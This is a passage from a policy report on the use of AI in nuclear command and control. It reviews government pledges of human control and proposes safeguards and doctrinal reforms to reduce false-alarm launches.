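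None of these surveys tested time pressure directly. *Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents a mathematical model in which stress and bias increase errors of judgment and decision time reduces them. The benefit of more time is an assumption of the model, so the model cannot be evidence for it. Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, warns that mental shortcuts are especially dangerous in a crisis, when information is incomplete.

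Singer gives a historical reason to value time. Leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and early in the 1962 missile crisis President Kennedy's advisers proposed some of their most dangerous options, which they later dropped. But they had days to reconsider. An extra minute could let a president hear that the radars had found nothing, or ask whether it was possible to wait, but it would do little for a president who spent it comparing three plans of attack.

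## Rules and measures that protect human judgment and time

Extra minutes help a leader who has reliable evidence and is free to wait. Governments have so far promised that a person will make the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they have done less to protect the assessment that person relies on or to remove the deadline for deciding.

### What governments have promised

The American promise appears in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. According to ChinaTalk, the administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch to the warning and advice that the president receives before deciding.

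That year, Britain, France and the United States made a similar promise in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It referred to "human control and involvement" instead of a human in the loop, but it too covered both informing decisions and carrying them out.

When they met on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that American officials had sought such a statement for a couple of years. He did not call it an agreement, but he considered it a success that both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. The sentence is much shorter than the American pledge and does not cover the information used to make the decision.

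A month later, Congress declared in a statement of policy in the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's decision. The statement has no penalties and no test for deciding which programs would violate it.

In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It called on nuclear-armed states to declare that systems using AI would remain under human control and would not start a nuclear attack on their own. Nearly 120 states voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten voted against it, including the United States and Russia. The American vote did not withdraw the country's 2022 pledge.

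| Commitment | Decision to launch | Carrying out the order | Assessment and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Covered | Covered | Covered where "critical" |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Covered | Covered | Covered where "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| American defence law, fiscal 2025 | Left with the president | Covered | Not mentioned |
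| United Nations, 2025 | Covered | Covered | Only in general terms |

The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2025 that four of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made political statements in favour of human control. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, names the four as the United States, France, Britain and China, which leaves Russia as the exception. In wider talks on autonomous weapons, Russian diplomats have argued that existing international law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how to keep control. Russia may also be avoiding a specific nuclear pledge because it would invite questions about how much freedom the crew in Perimeter's bunker has, but this is only a guess.

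### The position at the end of 2026

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The announcement gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted.

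On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the US-China AI incident channel as something the two governments had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By early December there was no clear public sign that it was working. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about an incident.

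Such a channel would probably be too slow to settle a missile alarm within ten minutes. It could be more useful when a warning system fails in a crisis and officers suspect sabotage. A prompt message blaming a runaway AI program would offer another explanation, though the receiving government would have to decide whether to believe it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

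Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two promises differ in scope, since most military decisions are not major actions. Both cover more than nuclear weapons, but neither requires a person to check the evidence.

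The understanding is also weaker in form than the 2024 sentence. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, again without details.

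Vladimir Putin joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen for the first meeting of all three leaders. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps in the joint statement for managing those risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports Putin's view that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

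The dialogue has little to build on. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The United States had broken off its strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and American and Chinese officials last held a meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. Before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) argued that a commitment by the leaders, with clear directives to begin talks, would be a significant outcome. The leaders made the commitment but published no timetable.

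### A person decides, but on what evidence

If software misjudges the sensor data and the president orders a launch as a result, the launch does not break the 2024 commitment to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, because a person gave the order.

The American pledge of 2022 could cover this case, but only if officials clearly defined "critical to informing". A strict reading would prevent a program from hiding a track from the crew without a person's approval, which would rule out some of the filtering that makes such programs attractive. Under a loose reading, an officer could satisfy the pledge by reading the program's conclusion aloud to the president. Su and colleagues found that states broadly agree on human control in nuclear decisions but have not clearly defined which actions it covers.

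Supporters of a narrow pledge reply that states will not make a broad one. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that people sometimes misstate the recommendation he had worked on as "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command and control), which he called "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to bring large benefits in detection and warning, and wants the restriction to apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi added that countries keep their military uses of AI secret, so it is hard to tell whether any of them is honouring even the existing statements.

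In February 2023 the US State Department published a proposed declaration on military AI that called for human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The final version, which dozens of other states endorsed from November 2023, left out that call.

A pledge to give up something a government does not want may change little. McGuire recalled that when he proposed the American pledge in 2021, Defense Department officials wondered why anyone would hand a launch decision to AI. The pledge still has some value, because a government that later wanted an automated launch system would have to break its word in public.

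Governments do not need a treaty to adopt safeguards on assessment. A false alarm endangers the country whose system produces it, so each government has its own reason to adopt them, whether or not its rivals do. The Federation of American Scientists recommended that the United States write explicit guidelines and measures for judging proposals to use AI in nuclear command. Participants in its workshop thought there was still time to do this because the modernisation of the American system was at an early stage. They were more concerned about AI outputs meant to support a rapid decision than about outputs that people could check without time pressure.

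### Safeguards for the assessment

Keeping at least one warning channel free of shared software has the best historical support. Direct sensor data showed that the missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false because it did not pass through the faulty equipment. A modern version of this channel would send basic satellite and radar readings to the command posts by a route that the AI system could not filter or alter. Higgins similarly proposes that decision-makers should always be able to check AI's conclusions against independent sources, and that warning systems should keep working if the AI fails.

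The main objection to a simpler second channel is that it may miss a faint missile that the AI has correctly detected, leaving officers with conflicting readings during a real attack. But the second channel does not need a veto. When it disagrees with the AI, it can lower the confidence that officers report and show them where to look for a fault.

Higgins also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. Suppose three programs each raise a false alarm in one harmless case out of 100, and the system issues a warning only when at least two of them raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, the system will issue a false warning in about one harmless case out of 3,400. If a tenth of each program's errors are common to all three, it will do so in about one out of 800. For a large nuclear attack, developers would have to train all the programs on simulations, perhaps based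 on the same intelligence, so the share of common errors could be much higher. Several programs therefore protect less well than a separate route from the sensors.

The case for showing officers uncertainty depends on which information is displayed. Laboratory results on displaying a machine's confidence are mixed, but the mine detection experiment gives some support for telling people a system's known false-alarm rate. No one can measure how often a program's score for a large nuclear attack is right, so a warning screen could state that the program has never been tested on a real attack and show the satellite and radar results separately.

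The useful part of the statistics fits into a one-minute briefing, though officers may object that a president cannot absorb them that quickly. An officer could say in a few seconds that satellite data indicate an attack and that the radars cannot confirm it for another six minutes. This would tell the president what waiting would gain.

Some direct evidence supports testing crews with false machine alarms. It comes mainly from Tao's small experiment, in which one obvious AI error made participants much less likely to follow the AI's later advice to strike. Exercises should also include simulated attacks that the machine reports correctly and others that it misses, so that crews do not learn to dismiss true warnings. Instructors should score crews on all three kinds of test. The exercises also need equipment separate from the live warning system, because a simulated attack caused the alarm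 of November 1979.

Such tests would measure how often crews miss false alarms, which the historical record cannot do. If crews caught all 30 false alarms in a varied set, officials could be 95 per cent confident that crews would miss fewer than about one in ten alarms of the same kind. To lower that limit to one in 100, crews would have to catch about 300 in a row. The result would apply only to the faults that the test designers had thought of, and crews who expect a test may be more alert than usual.

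Practising without the software would also help, because a backup that works without AI is of little use if nobody on the shift can operate it. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop worried that people who rely on AI would lose their own skills and panic if it failed.

Requiring officers to give a reason for accepting a program's answer, as well as for overruling it, is the measure with the least evidence. If an officer must justify overruling the program but can accept its answer with one click, agreeing is easier, especially for a junior officer. Requiring a reason for both would remove that difference. No experiment on missile warning has tested the idea, and in the hiring study, reminding people of their responsibility had little effect on how much they checked.

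Officers could also satisfy the rule with a stock phrase, and even ten seconds spent on it is a noticeable part of a three-minute assessment. A better version would require them to name the sensor reading that supports their conclusion and one that could contradict it. This resembles the comparison that SAC required after June 1980, and it would be easy to test in exercises before it became a rule.

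### Giving up launch on warning

Some reforms would give leaders more time to decide than any improvement in software could. The Federation of American Scientists recommended comparing AI with these reforms, including changes in doctrine, before adopting it. Higgins also favors using AI to support leaders' decisions without necessarily speeding them up, because states might otherwise rush to automate their responses.

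Giving up launch on warning would have the largest effect. To do so, a government would remove the option from its war plans, stop practising it and tell its officers to prepare the leader to ride out an attack. A false alarm could still cause fear and raise alert levels, but the leader would not have to decide whether to retaliate before knowing whether warheads had landed.

The usual objection is that the United States could lose the missiles in its silos. Public estimates in 2025 put about 400 warheads on those missiles and more than twice as many on submarine missiles, although some submarines are always in port. The country would therefore keep a large force even if an attack destroyed every silo. The more serious problem is that the command network is vulnerable. Blair's remedy is to build communications that could survive an attack, which would take years and a lot of money.

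The objection is stronger for Russia, which keeps a larger share of its warheads on land, and perhaps for China, which has filled more than 100 new silos. Both countries would find it hard to copy the American policy without more confidence in their mobile launchers and submarines.

Critics also point out that a rival could not verify that a country had given up launch on warning. Some benefits, such as easing the rival's fear of a sudden strike, do depend on the rival believing it. But the main benefit is that a country that has really done so cannot launch in response to a false alarm, and this holds whatever the rival believes.

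### Lowering alert levels

Governments could go further and make a quick launch physically impossible. Crews might remove warheads from missiles, take out parts needed for launch, or lock switches that technicians would have to go to each silo to reset. Restoring the missiles would take hours, days or weeks, depending on the method.

The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1991 by taking nuclear weapons off alert without first negotiating a treaty. That September, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with 450 older missiles already due for retirement. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded within days by taking about 500 missiles off alert. However, relations were improving quickly at the time, and many of the weapons were due to be retired anyway.

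Under a 1994 agreement, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other. This added almost no time to a launch, because setting a missile to its wartime target is already part of the launch procedure and crews can do it in a few minutes at most.

Opponents of lower alert levels fear that a crisis would set off a race to return missiles to high alert. If each side can ready 20 missiles per day and one secretly starts two days early, it gains a lead of 40 missiles. With one warhead on each, those missiles could threaten at most 40 of the other side's 400 silos. With ten on each, as the heaviest Russian missiles can carry, they could in theory target every silo. The side that was behind would then have a strong reason to rush its own missiles back to alert.

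Supporters of taking missiles off alert reply that submarines at sea would prevent the leading side from winning a race to restore them. An agreement could leave some submarines ready, put the tightest limits on missiles with many warheads, and let inspectors check whether crews had begun restoring missiles to alert. This would work better for the United States than for a country with few submarines on patrol. Such an agreement is also a distant prospect, because New START is gone and no inspections are under way. Inspection matters much more for taking missiles off alert than for giving up launch on warning, because a rival who secretly kept missiles on alert could gain a real military advantage.

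### Orders that wait for confirmation

A leader could instead issue a launch order while the incoming missiles were still in flight, and forces would carry it out only if nuclear explosions confirmed the attack. The preliminary command in Russia's Perimeter system gives leaders a similar option. American launch orders already contain a start time, so a delayed launch would not be entirely new to crews.

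In Blair's timeline, the launch order leaves the Pentagon about three minutes after the president makes a choice. If the president no longer had to get the silo missiles away before impact, the sum for a 30-minute flight would be:

30 − 1 − 3 − 6 − 3 = 17 minutes

This is seven minutes more than under launch on warning, a larger gain than instant detection and assessment could provide. A mistaken decision would also not cause a launch as long as the confirmation worked. The advantage shrinks if submarine missiles are heading for Washington, because a 15-minute flight would still leave only two minutes.

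It is hard to decide who should confirm the attack. If crews must receive a second message before they fire, an enemy could prevent retaliation by destroying the senders. If they fire unless someone cancels the order, a communications failure after a false alarm could start a war. Designers could require both evidence of several nuclear explosions and a decision by a surviving commander. Sensors on US navigation satellites can detect nuclear explosions, so the evidence need not come from the missile-warning system. But the commander would need protected communications, and the silo missiles might be destroyed before both conditions were met.

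### Launch notices and shared warning data

Advance notice of launches can prevent an alarm from reaching a leader, although it does not lengthen the decision time. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of tests of long-range land-based and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would continue to observe the 1988 agreement. China notified the United States before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, although no standing agreement between the two countries required it to.

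Launch notices fail if they do not reach the warning crews, as happened in Russia with the Norwegian rocket in 1995. Ordinary software could reduce that risk by comparing each new track with the list of announced launches and showing the crew any match. An attacker might announce a test as cover for a real strike, but a notice for one missile could not account for hundreds, and crews would still track the announced missile in case it left its expected path.

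India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles. The agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles, but a larger gap is that advance notice can't cover accidental launches, such as the BrahMos cruise missile that India fired by mistake in 2022. After an accidental launch, the country responsible needs to call the other immediately. India took two days to acknowledge the 2022 launch publicly.

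Sharing warning data would help with unannounced launches. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would exchange warning data on missile and space launches. A temporary centre in Colorado had already shown that this was possible, when officers from both countries worked there together around New Year 2000 in case the date change caused computer faults that produced false warnings. The permanent centre never opened. The two governments first argued about taxes and legal liability, and their relations later became too poor for the project to continue.

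Military officials worry that shared data would reveal what their sensors cannot detect. The 2000 plan would have limited this risk by having officers exchange processed information, such as the time and place of a launch, instead of raw sensor readings. A worse problem is that the suspected attacker would be supplying the evidence of its own innocence. If it would report "no launch" whether or not it had fired, its report should not change anyone's mind.

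Shared data would be more informative when it came from a country other than the suspected attacker. American satellites could have helped Russian officers identify a Norwegian rocket. Chinese satellites might one day help resolve an alarm between the United States and Russia, if both trusted China not to take sides. In Shenzhen, Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among the three countries, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Launch notices would be an easy first use, because each government would reveal little and could check many of the others' notices with its own sensors.
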